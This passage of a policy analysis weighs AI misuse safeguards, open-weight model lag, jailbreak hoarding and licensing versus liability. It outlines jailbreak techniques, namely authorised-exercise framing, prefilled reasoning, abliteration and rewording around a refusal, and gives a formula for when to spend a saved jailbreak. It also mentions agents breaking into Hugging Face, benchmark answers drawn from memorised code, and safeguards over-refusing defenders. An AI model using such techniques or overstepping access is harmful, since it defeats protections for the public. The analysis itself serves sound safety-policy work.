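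The benefit is smaller when there are many more attackers. With 1,000 people, the same safeguards still cut expected successes by 90 per cent, but they cut the chance of at least one catastrophe by only 37 per cent, from almost 100 per cent to 63 per cent. An estimate of e should therefore use the measure that fits the danger. Expected successes are a good measure for data theft, where each attack does separate damage, while the chance of any success may be better for a pandemic.

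Delay can also be valuable if people use the time to prepare. Clymer and colleagues note that measures outside the model can make attacks less likely to succeed, or less harmful if they do. For example, if a safeguard delays attackers by a year, defenders could use AI to fix important software flaws before attackers exploit them. If defenders do nothing, most of the risk may return when the delay ends.

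### Jailbreaks saved for stronger models

An attacker with a good jailbreak may do better to keep it secret until a stronger AI model comes out. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that we may therefore overestimate today's safeguards, and sets out a simple model of the attacker's choice.

Let h be the jailbreak's half-life, the number of months after which it has a 50 per cent chance of still working. Let τ be the time AI capabilities take to double. The model assumes that each doubling adds the same amount to what the attacker can gain. If a jailbreak would earn $100 today, it would earn $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. The expected value of waiting Δ months, compared with using the jailbreak now, is:

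U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

The first part is the chance that the jailbreak survives, and the second is the increase in its value. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to wait, h/ln 2 − τ, or zero if that is negative, where h is the jailbreak's half-life and τ is the doubling time. The post uses a doubling time of about 4.3 months, based on METR's measurements of the length of task that models can complete. Waiting is then worthwhile if the half-life is more than about three months. The attacker should wait a little over four months if the half-life is six months, and about 13 months if it is a year.

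These figures overstate the case for waiting. With the six-month half-life, waiting raises the expected gain by only 22 per cent, with a 40 per cent chance that the jailbreak stops working before the attacker uses it. A criminal who needs money now would probably use it immediately. With the one-year half-life, waiting nearly doubles the expected gain, but the jailbreak is more likely than not to stop working first. Patient groups with several jailbreaks can accept such odds more easily, so waiting suits states better than lone attackers.

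Nobody knows how long a secret jailbreak typically keeps working. The post mentions an estimate that unknown software flaws survive for a median of about five years before someone discloses them. Jailbreaks may not last as long, because a developer can disable one it doesn't know about by retraining its filters or replacing the model. The post offers no direct evidence that anyone is hoarding jailbreaks, but describes it as reasonably likely that some very well-funded groups are.

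The post also suggests that some skilled attackers haven't started looking for jailbreaks because current models aren't useful enough to them. As models improve, more skilled attackers may try to break the safeguards, so e could fall even if nobody is hoarding jailbreaks and the safeguards stay equally strong.

Developers can reduce the problem by making it more profitable to report a jailbreak than to save it. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets once the price falls to what a novice might pay. This would keep cheap jailbreaks away from amateurs, but a state could decline to sell. Saved jailbreaks are therefore a modest reason to lower e for determined individuals, and a reason to use the bottom of an already low range for states.

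### Blocked defenders and researchers

Safeguards also block people trying to improve security. Willison (2026) quotes an article in *The Atlantic* in which the security expert Katie Moussouris describes a report about getting around Fable 5's safeguards. The testers gave the model deliberately insecure code. Fable refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when they asked it to "fix this code", and they completed the work with some manual steps. Moussouris considered this normal defensive use. A small change of wording got past the refusal, which, if she is right, had hindered a defender.

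Wrongly blocked requests can outnumber malicious ones because malicious requests are rare. Suppose 100 out of 10 million requests are malicious. A classifier that catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of the rest stops 95 malicious requests and about 50,000 harmless ones, or more than 500 harmless requests for every malicious one.

Some side effects of safeguards lower e, the share of added risk they remove. If safeguards prevent eight out of ten added attacks but also stop defenders from fixing a flaw that leads to one more attack, they remove 70 per cent of the added risk, not 80. Other side effects, such as a delayed vaccine or a wasted afternoon, don't directly change the risk of misuse, but they affect whether the release is worthwhile.

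The comparison also depends on what the developer would have done otherwise. Defenders whom the safeguards block are worse off than they would be with an unguarded model. But if the developer would have withheld the model, those defenders lose nothing from the safeguards, and other defenders gain. After the GTG-1002 campaign, Anthropic made a similar case for releasing models that attackers could misuse. It argued that the same abilities that attackers misuse make Claude crucial for cyber defence, and said its investigators had used Claude extensively to analyse the attack.

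Giving vetted users fewer restrictions, as Anthropic does for some security teams, reduces how much legitimate work the safeguards block. Anthropic's own cases suggest that vetting may be essential in biology. Two researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins for what looked largely like medical purposes, and the classifier let most of the work through. Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, not to judge whether an expert's new molecule was meant as a medicine or a poison.

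Anthropic relies on classifiers for general release, but it concluded that where intent is this hard to judge, "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", and that only trusted-user programmes can offer the most advanced biological abilities safely. This conclusion supports layered defences against novices asking about known weapons, but limited release for the most advanced biological work.

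## How much risk a release adds when rivals have similar models

A release adds risk only by giving attackers something they could not have got otherwise, so the added risk, A, shrinks as other models catch up. Safeguards remove a share of A, so the remaining harm depends on how large A would be without them.

Suppose releasing a model without safeguards adds 1 unit of risk a month until another available model is as good, and 0.1 units a month afterward, because some attackers still find the released model cheaper or easier to use. The release then adds 12 units in its first year if rivals need a year to catch up, and 4.8 units if they need four months.

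Rivals' open-weight models matter most when estimating how much risk a release adds, because users can remove the safeguards and developers can't withdraw the models. Rivals' closed models also matter, to the extent that attackers can jailbreak them.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in its newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This was slightly longer than the lag in October 2025, and Epoch AI had earlier estimated the average at three months.

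The figure comes from an index that combines many tests into one score, so the lag for any single ability can be quite different. On a test of reading photographs of half-built furniture, for example, the lag was about seven months. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6, a strong open-weight model from April 2026, ran from about 148 to 159, which is wider than the average gap of 8 points.

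Open models may be further behind than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, which are harder for developers to train for, and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also mentions that private testers often use outside companies to host the open models, and poor hosting may lower the models' scores and exaggerate the gap.

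AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that these models trail the frontier in cyber ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February.

AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. One required a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing body, also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 in cyber ability, but considered its overall ability closer to that of GPT-5.2, which came out six months before it.

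AISI notes several limits to its estimate. It treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence because it used fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The networks also had no active defenders. AISI didn't try to get the best possible performance out of the open models, so they may be slightly more capable than they appeared. The results apply only to cyber ability. In April 2026, AISI saw one of the largest jumps it had recorded, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It could not predict from these results whether open models would match that jump, though one came close within weeks.

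### GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it decided to hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that he knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay before.

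Z.ai screened risky requests to GLM-5.3, monitored the model's work and trained it to refuse malicious tasks. Only the training goes with the weights, so someone who runs the model on their own machines can leave out the screening and monitoring.

A month after the weights came out, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that, in Anthropic's tests, the model could build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview could. The table shows some of these results beside those of Irregular, a security research company.

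| Test | GLM-5.3 | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Complete attacks on known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser | 50 of 410 attempts (12%) | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 (14%) |
| Anthropic's internal test of taking full control of a running program | 4% of 100 tasks | Mythos Preview: 6%; Opus 4.6, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3: none |
| Irregular's multi-stage attacks on simulated networks | 3 of 13 scenarios, each at least once | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test |

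A difference of six successes in 410 attempts could easily be chance. Anthropic's researchers also worked with GLM-5.3 as an attacker might. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes a test in which a researcher supervised the model for less than an hour over a day. The model found unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read any file on the computer of someone who opened a malicious web page. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a working attack after 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of its own work. This cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

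The safeguards gave little protection. GLM-5.3 refused a directly malicious request, but Anthropic got past the refusal in three ways:

- When researchers presented the request as an authorised security exercise, the model went along with it 64 per cent of the time.
- When they also wrote the start of the model's private reasoning for it, so that it carried on as if it had already agreed, the figure was 92 per cent.
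- When they altered the weights to suppress refusals, a technique known as abliteration, it was 100 per cent.

Abliteration cut the refusal rate from over 90 per cent to 3 per cent or less on two of three sets of harmful requests. The altered model kept broadly similar scientific ability, whereas jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse. Attackers wouldn't need to alter the model themselves, because several developers had put altered versions online within days of the launch. According to Fasano and colleagues, none of these attacks succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards in place.

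Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells closed models, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* speculates that companies like Anthropic are losing customers to cheaper open models that are nearly as good. A report that open models are dangerous also supports Anthropic's case for government testing.

But other testers broadly agree with it about GLM-5.3's ability. Kumari reports that CAISI assessed the model on 17 September and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, about four months behind the best US models. Some of those US models were available only to vetted users, so GLM-5.3 was probably less far behind the models the public could use. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's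 attack tasks and got the best result the company had recorded for an open model.

Irregular also found a reason to distrust some of these scores. It asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that memorised code contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot the change without understanding the flaw, but this doesn't help it find flaws that nobody has discovered yet. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so memorisation doesn't clearly give GLM-5.3 an advantage over Mythos Preview. The unknown browser flaws are better evidence of real ability than any score.

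The cost of running the full model will keep out some amateurs, but not a criminal group that expects to steal more than $8,000. Tom's Hardware argues that few criminals could afford it. The model needs something like eight high-end chips, which cost about $30 an hour to rent, and at that rate writing 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) would take eleven and a half days and cost over $8,000. That estimate assumes one user has all the chips to himself, whereas a hosting company spreads the hardware over many customers. AISI estimated that a whole attack run of 100 million tokens with GLM-5.2 cost about $46 at advertised prices, though that count probably included a lot of text the model only read.

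### What the months are worth

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and Z.ai planned to release the weights of GLM-5.3 around 28 August, a little under five months (143 days) later. If no company had sold a model of this class in the meantime, withholding Mythos Preview could have kept such abilities from the public for about that long.

In practice it gained less time, because OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on sale on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. AISI counts GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview in the April jump. An expert who could jailbreak GPT-5.5, as AISI's testers did, did not have to wait five months for comparable help. Someone who could not jailbreak any model still had to wait for GLM-5.3.

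The same dates allow a rough estimate of how much risk the release of Fable 5 added. The model came out on 9 June, 80 days before the weights were expected, and Anthropic had it switched off for 19 of those days. That leaves about two months in which it was on sale and no open model was comparable. If its safeguards removed 80 per cent of the added risk, the release added as much cyber risk in that time as 12 days without safeguards would have. It would have kept adding some risk afterwards if GLM-5.3 is the weaker model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 without safeguards, on a test of finding flaws in source code, but the scores come from Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3.

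A head start over attackers makes people safer only if defenders use it to fix flaws, and the benefit depends on how fast they do so. Anthropic says the organisations in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had a similar model. But each flaw stays dangerous until somebody writes a patch and users install it. If defenders eliminate 10 per cent of the remaining flaws each month, 59 per cent are left after five months, compared with 17 per cent if they eliminate 30 per cent a month.

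A published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, expected attacks on known but unpatched flaws to increase in the following months. The test with GLM-5.3-Flash, which started from public information and cost $20.40, shows how cheap such attacks may become. If flaws are found faster than users install patches, attackers could even benefit for a while.

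The head start is also worth less if defenders don't need the withheld model. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos. Aisle, a security company with a product to sell, claimed that its own system did better than Mythos in several tests. But if defenders can find the bugs by other means, some attackers can too, so releasing the model would also add less risk.

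Defences against biological attacks take longer to build than software patches, which a company can send out in days. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, calls for more rigorous screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which requires many suppliers to change what they do and perhaps new laws. Five months is enough to begin such work but probably not to finish it. However, attackers are also slowed by the laboratory work they have to do.

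The lag in biology may differ from the lag in hacking. GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, a successor to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released with special biological safeguards in 2025. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the US models in its comparison. Much of the help that those safeguards restricted in 2025 is therefore probably now available in a downloadable model, but overall ability is only a rough guide to ability in biology.

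### How a release changes the lead

These lags arose while American companies were selling most of their best models, and those sales may help keep the lag short. Once a model is on sale, rivals can distill it by training their own models on its answers. In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, the White House accused foreign actors of doing this without permission but said the copies did not match the original's full performance.

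*Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* disputes that. It reports that GLM-5.1, which Z.ai released two months after Opus 4.6 and allegedly distilled from it, beat Opus 4.6 on the post's own private test of finding and exploiting flaws, including one that had allowed attackers to take over accounts at a large American bank. This is only one test, and on AISI's much larger set of tasks even the later GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.6. Still, a distilled model can shorten the lag without being better than the original.

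Suppose rivals would take eight months to match a model if it were withheld, but only five if it were released and they could distill it. Releasing it then brings every later open copy forward by three months. The risk added by the copies' earlier arrival belongs in A even if nobody jailbreaks the released model, and misuse safeguards don't remove that risk unless they also stop distillation.

GLM-5.3 is a reason not to overstate how much releasing a model helps rivals catch up by copying it. Z.ai's model matched Mythos Preview less than five months after Anthropic announced it, even though Anthropic never sold Mythos Preview to the public. Fable 5 had been available for only about seven weeks when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, so Z.ai had little time to copy it. Z.ai may have learned more from earlier Claude models, or done most of the work itself.

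Competition can have a similar effect to distillation. A successful product shows rivals what customers will pay for and pressures them to respond, as ChatGPT did with Google and Microsoft. Announcing a model but withholding it avoids only part of that pressure, because rivals still learn that such a model is possible.

The danger that someone will steal a withheld model makes A smaller. If there is a 30 per cent chance that a particular state will steal the model anyway, then a release adds only 70 per cent as much risk from that state as it would if the weights were secure. An individual extremist can't steal weights from a well-defended company, so the possibility of theft hardly reduces the risk that a release adds from him.

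Internal use is also dangerous. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. But the company would use the model internally whether or not it released it, so this danger cancels out of A unless a release means that careless staff no longer have the model or gives the company a reason to run it more.

### Does an unguarded model help novices in the laboratory?

A release also adds little risk if the model gives attackers little help, even if rivals are far behind. In hacking, the model can do most of the attack itself, but a biological weapon requires someone to carry out physical work, and instructions may not be what a novice lacks.

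In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices either to use AI models or to rely on the internet alone while attempting laboratory tasks that together represent the steps of building a virus from genetic material. In the group with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the group without it.

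This is the best direct evidence that models of that period didn't turn beginners into capable virologists, but it is weaker evidence that they gave no help. The percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the true effect could be anything from cutting the completion rate by three quarters to nearly tripling it. The group with AI also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant.

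The trial took place in the summer of 2025 with the models available then. Trials of this kind will always describe older models, because novices need weeks to attempt the work and researchers need months more to analyse and publish the results. By the time this one appeared in February 2026, Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6. The result can't establish how much an unguarded Fable 5 would help, and it doesn't cover the well-funded teams of specialists that worry Anthropic most when it comes to novel weapons.

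Quicker tests have the opposite weakness. Epoch AI has pointed out that developers' tests of biological risk mostly measure a model's knowledge and leave out much of the practical difficulty of laboratory work. In Anthropic's trial with Claude Opus 4, for example, participants only wrote plans. Estimates of A based on written tests will probably be too high for novices, and estimates based on the laboratory trial may be too low for newer models.

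### "Others will release it anyway"

OpenAI applied this reasoning to its open-weight model gpt-oss. Özcan and colleagues recount that in July 2025 the company delayed the release for more safety tests. Its staff trained the model for malicious tasks to see how dangerous somebody else could make it. They concluded that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models, open or closed, and OpenAI released it in August.

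The test was sensible because it measured what attackers could do after removing the safeguards. Later events also supported part of the reasoning. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests, so if OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss, attackers would have waited only a few weeks for a substitute.

The comparison with closed models is less convincing, because a closed model with good safeguards may be more capable than gpt-oss and still give most attackers less help. Closed models, unlike other open models, therefore belong in the baseline only to the extent that people can jailbreak them.

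Özcan and colleagues object that the standard keeps changing and that the company sets it internally, with no outside check. If each new model is allowed to be 10 per cent more dangerous than the last, ten releases multiply the danger by about 2.6 without any developer taking a substantial step. Jailbreak ratings based on capability gain have the same flaw. A developer could avoid it by comparing each model with a fixed baseline, as OpenAI does when it measures biological help against the tools available in 2021, but then the test no longer measures what the release adds.

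Even an accurate estimate by each developer can lead all of them astray. Suppose three companies have equally dangerous models. Attackers need only one, so the first release does most of the damage. These figures are invented:

| Companies that release | Total risk | Risk added by the latest release |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – |
| One | 10 | 10 |
| Two | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| Three | 11 | 0.5 |

If each company expects the other two to release, each correctly concludes that its own model would add only 0.5. So all three release, and the total risk is 11, whereas it would have been zero if all three had held back. Their separate estimates add up to only 1.5, and nobody seems to be responsible for the other 9.5.

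The reasoning is much weaker when a company is unsure what its rivals will do. If there is a 10 per cent chance that neither of the others would release, a company's own release adds 1.45 on average, almost three times as much as before. Most of that comes from the case in which it would have been the only one to release. Companies can also be wrong about each other. Each may be waiting to see what the others do, and if one releases because it assumes the others will, its release then leads them to do so. OpenAI's rule about rivals is more careful, since it applies only after another developer has released a comparable model.

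A company can be right that somebody will eventually release a similar model and still be responsible for the risk its own release adds until then. That period varies in length. DeepSeek and Alibaba were weeks behind gpt-oss, while GLM-5.3 was almost five months behind Mythos Preview.

A company that withholds its model while the other two release theirs reduces the total risk only slightly, from 11 to 10.5 with the figures in the table. Safeguards have a similar limit. If all three companies' safeguards remove 90 per cent of the risk, the total falls to 1.1. But if one company publishes its weights without effective safeguards, attackers use that model and the total returns to about 10.

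## Who besides the developer can stop a release

The dangerous valley exists because a developer accepts more risk than society should. Holding back work on safeguards would keep some models out of the valley, but it would also remove protection from models that developers would release anyway. The alternative is to keep the safeguards and make release harder to justify, either by charging the developer for the harm or by letting somebody else block the release.

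### Licensing and liability

Guest and colleagues recommend licensing, which would let a regulator block a deployment that carries more risk than society is willing to accept. The regulator would decide before the release, presumably using test results and the developer's argument that the model is safe.

The benefit of licensing depends on how well the regulator can tell good safeguards from bad ones. Suppose half of all developers have safeguards that remove 99 per cent of the added risk, A, the other half have safeguards that remove 81 per cent, and all of them want to release. Without a regulator, the average release adds 0.1A. A regulator that refuses every model with the weaker safeguards cuts the average to 0.005A per application. A regulator that identifies and refuses only half of those models cuts it to about 0.05A.

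A strict regulator would also refuse to license any dangerous model without safeguards, which would make p0 zero. Any imperfect safeguard that got a model licensed would then raise risk. That doesn't count against licensing, because the regulator's job is to approve only releases whose benefits to society outweigh the remaining risk.

Breakable safeguards may make licensing less likely, though. Guest and colleagues warn that a false sense of security can stop people from taking other precautions, such as setting up a licensing regime.

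Liability leaves the decision with the developer but makes it pay for the damage. In the invented example used earlier to illustrate the valley, the developer gains $10 billion from a release and bears 5 per cent of the $1,000 billion that a catastrophe costs, so it would release the model if the chance of catastrophe was below 20 per cent. If a court could make the developer pay for all the damage, that threshold would fall to 1 per cent.

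That limit is stricter than society's limit of 3 per cent, because the developer would pay for all the damage but collect only a third of the gain. If the chance of the damage were 2 per cent, the developer would withhold a model with an expected net benefit to society of $10 billion. But if the company had only $50 billion to lose, full liability would change nothing, because the company would still bear only 5 per cent of the damage and would still release the model at any chance below 20 per cent.

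### Why paying for the damage isn't enough

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) identifies another weakness, which remains even if the developer can pay. Its economic model has one developer, N identical households, and two periods representing the short run and the long run. The developer chooses how many people may use its product in each period and what to charge. Each user does some harm to every household, but nobody knows at the start how much. The developer expects less harm than everyone else does.

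Let v be what the product is worth to a user, after subtracting any harm the user expects it to do to him personally. As a monopolist, the developer can charge v. Let c_d be the harm that the developer expects each user to do to any one household, and c_s the harm that society expects. The developer suffers from the harm only as one household does, so in the second period it releases the product if:

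v ≥ c_d

Society has to count the harm to everyone, so it gains only if, roughly:

v ≥ N × c_s

The developer's test is therefore too easy to pass, because it leaves out the harm to others and uses an optimistic estimate. Suppose v is $100, there are 1,000 households, and society expects each user to do 20 cents of harm to every household. One more user then does $200 of expected harm for a benefit of $100. If the developer expects only 5 cents of harm per household, it still goes ahead.

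Making the developer pay for the damage once it happens removes only the first error. The developer now counts the harm to all 1,000 households, but it expects 5 cents of harm to each, so it expects to pay $50 and still goes ahead. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that such charges fail to align the developer's incentives with society's, both when it decides how much to test and whether to release. The regulator can't just adjust the charge to offset the developer's optimism, because it can't observe what the developer believes.

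In this example, a charge set in advance from society's estimate would be $200 per user, which would stop the release. Guerreiro and colleagues find that such charges can produce the right long-run decision but may lead the developer to experiment too much first. One likely reason is that an optimistic developer expects the results to make everyone else optimistic too.

Their solution is mandatory approval in two stages:

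1. The regulator either approves the product for immediate release or requires a test on a limited number of users, and sets that number.
2. After the test, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to permit full release or withdraw the product.

In the model, this achieves the best outcome for society, given society's own assessment of the risk. Guerreiro and colleagues point to similar arrangements. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority created a "regulatory sandbox" in 2015, where firms try new products on limited groups of customers, and more than 50 financial regulators have since done the same. Governments have also run restricted trials of driverless cars.

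The comparison with AI misuse is imperfect. In the model, harm grows in proportion to the number of users, so a small test does little damage. But if an AI system could help build a biological weapon, a single user might do catastrophic damage during a test. Vetted testers are unlikely to include such a user, which makes the test safer but less informative.

In the model, if μ people take part in the test, the chance of learning something is (μ/κ)^α, where κ is the number of people needed to be certain of learning something and α describes how hard it is to learn from a small group. Suppose κ is a million and 10,000 people take part. The chance is 1 per cent if α is 1 and 63 per cent if α is 0.1.

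A few specialists can show a regulator that misuse safeguards are breakable, because they can find a jailbreak within days, and Guerreiro and colleagues count red-teaming as a kind of test. But a small group can't show how many criminals would try to break the safeguards or how soon they would give up, and the removed share, e, depends on both.

The second stage also depends on being able to withdraw a model. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a product withdrawn after the first period does no harm in the second. That is nearly true of a hosted model used for hacking, since an attacker who loses access loses the help, but not of open-weight models or of attackers who have already saved the instructions they needed. The ability to withdraw a model, which Guest and colleagues recommend, therefore helps little with the most dangerous biological abilities, where preventing harm depends almost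 entirely on the regulator getting the first stage right.

### Powers that governments have

No government power in force in late 2026 amounts to two-stage approval. The main ones differ in who makes the decision and when.

| Power | Who decides | Main evidence | Effect on a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pre-release testing, under the order of 2 June 2026 | The developer, which chooses whether to take part | Classified tests of cyber ability | Cannot block it |
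| US export controls | The federal government | No published standard for jailbreaks | Can cut off foreign users, and in June 2026 cut off everyone |
| European Union's AI Act | The European Commission | Developers' documents and the Commission's own evaluations | Can restrict or withdraw a model within the EU, and fine the developer |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | State authorities | Developers' safety plans and incident reports | Can fine the developer |

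The US order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop classified tests of cyber ability. It lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) set the level at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners.

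The tests in the order measure what a model can do in cyber attacks. They don't have to cover biology or how well the safeguards work. So the government could learn that the unguarded model is dangerous (premise 1) without learning whether releasing it with safeguards adds much risk. Anthropic has promised to fill part of this gap by giving government testers early access to its safeguards as well as its models, and help from its technical staff.

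Thirty days is more than some outside testers get. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft called for 90 days and that officials had discussed making the review mandatory. The final order rules out using its testing provisions to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

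Developers have used the voluntary route. According to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, Google said it was giving the government early access to Gemini 4 Argon, and it initially released the model only to vetted cybersecurity experts. But outsiders can't easily judge how demanding the process is, because the White House finalised the framework in August without publishing it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September.

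The government has also gone well beyond that framework. Ten days after the order, it used export controls against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This was consistent with the order, which disclaims licensing only under its own testing provisions and does not affect other laws. Later that month, the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with separate approval for each customer, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. This was only a request, but OpenAI had good reason to agree because a rival had just lost its best model.

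Export controls are a clumsy way to stop a dangerous release because they restrict access by nationality, which is a poor indicator of whether someone is a criminal. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide to the June directive by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality, which Anthropic couldn't do. Once companies can check, a similar directive might leave a model on sale to American attackers.

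The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. It has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It can also evaluate a model itself instead of relying on the developer's account. A developer that refuses to comply risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

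But developers don't need the Commission's approval before they release a model, so unless the Commission acts very quickly, it intervenes after the public has had access. That works better for hosted models than for downloadable ones. The Commission's order also covers only the European market, so an attacker elsewhere could keep using the model, and one in Europe might hide his location.

In 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have prohibited developers from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed this ban but kept duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. The ban would have written a version of premise 4 into law, because a court would have had to assess how much risk remained with the safeguards in place. Under the final text, a developer can release a model with weak safeguards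 as long as it describes them honestly.

Illinois requires audits under SB 315. An auditor could discover that a classifier works less well than the developer claims, or that staff skipped a test. Such a finding stops a release only if somebody has a duty to act on it. An audit that checks whether a company follows its own plan also does little if the plan is weak.

A bill introduced in Congress on 10 November 2026 would go further than any of these laws. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the American AI Security Act would make developers submit covered models to the NSA before release, and again after substantial changes. The review would cover biological, chemical and radiological weapons as well as cyber attacks. It would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations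 before deploying the model.

This is the closest of the American proposals to the licensing that Guest and colleagues recommend, but the developer may go ahead if the government misses its deadline. That protects companies from endless delay, but it means an understaffed agency would approve models by default. Much would also depend on whether the NSA could recommend against release. If it could only ask for better safeguards, the review would be biased towards release, as OpenAI's internal review is.

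The US government can also punish a company after a release. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. A federal task force is considering how existing liability laws might apply to AI. A penalty for deception discourages a developer from exaggerating its safeguards, which would help customers and regulators judge them more accurately. It protects much less against a developer that honestly overestimates its safeguards.

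### Checks that companies have agreed to

On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment and to have internal teams check that the monitoring works. Under the accord, outside auditors then check the monitoring and the internal teams' work, and an independent committee of each company's board reviews the audits.

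Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also agreed to aim for the board committees to meet by then.

The board committee is the only body in this arrangement that might stop a release, and it belongs to the company. Baker Botts says the committee enforces repairs when the audits find problems. The accord has no formal way to enforce its terms, and it doesn't appear to cover developers that didn't sign. Much of the accord concerns models that break into systems on their own, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, so an auditor could confirm that a company controls its agents well and learn little about whether customers can jailbreak them.

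Outside evaluators embedded in a company could see more than an auditor who visits once a year. With daily access, they could tell whether staff had doubts about a classifier before launch, or whether a deadline had changed the standard for passing a test. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to this arrangement, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. But Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* points out that the companies can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. Unless a contract or law protects them, evaluators can warn about a release but can't stop it.

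The UK AI Security Institute relies on voluntary access to models, which developers can refuse. Its experts found several of the most serious jailbreaks of 2026 before the affected models went on sale. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that neither company would let the institute test its new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. Whatever the companies' reasons, a developer that can choose its testers can avoid those most likely to find embarrassing flaws.

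### How outside control can go wrong

A regulator, like a developer, can mistake breakable safeguards for adequate ones. According to Anthropic, the American testing centre formerly called CAISI considered the safeguards on Fable 5 extraordinarily strong. The centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Associated Press reported in November that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, although its findings on GLM-5.3 had become public in September. Former officials also said that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics worry this could let politics influence the findings, while others think it could bring the centre more money and attention.

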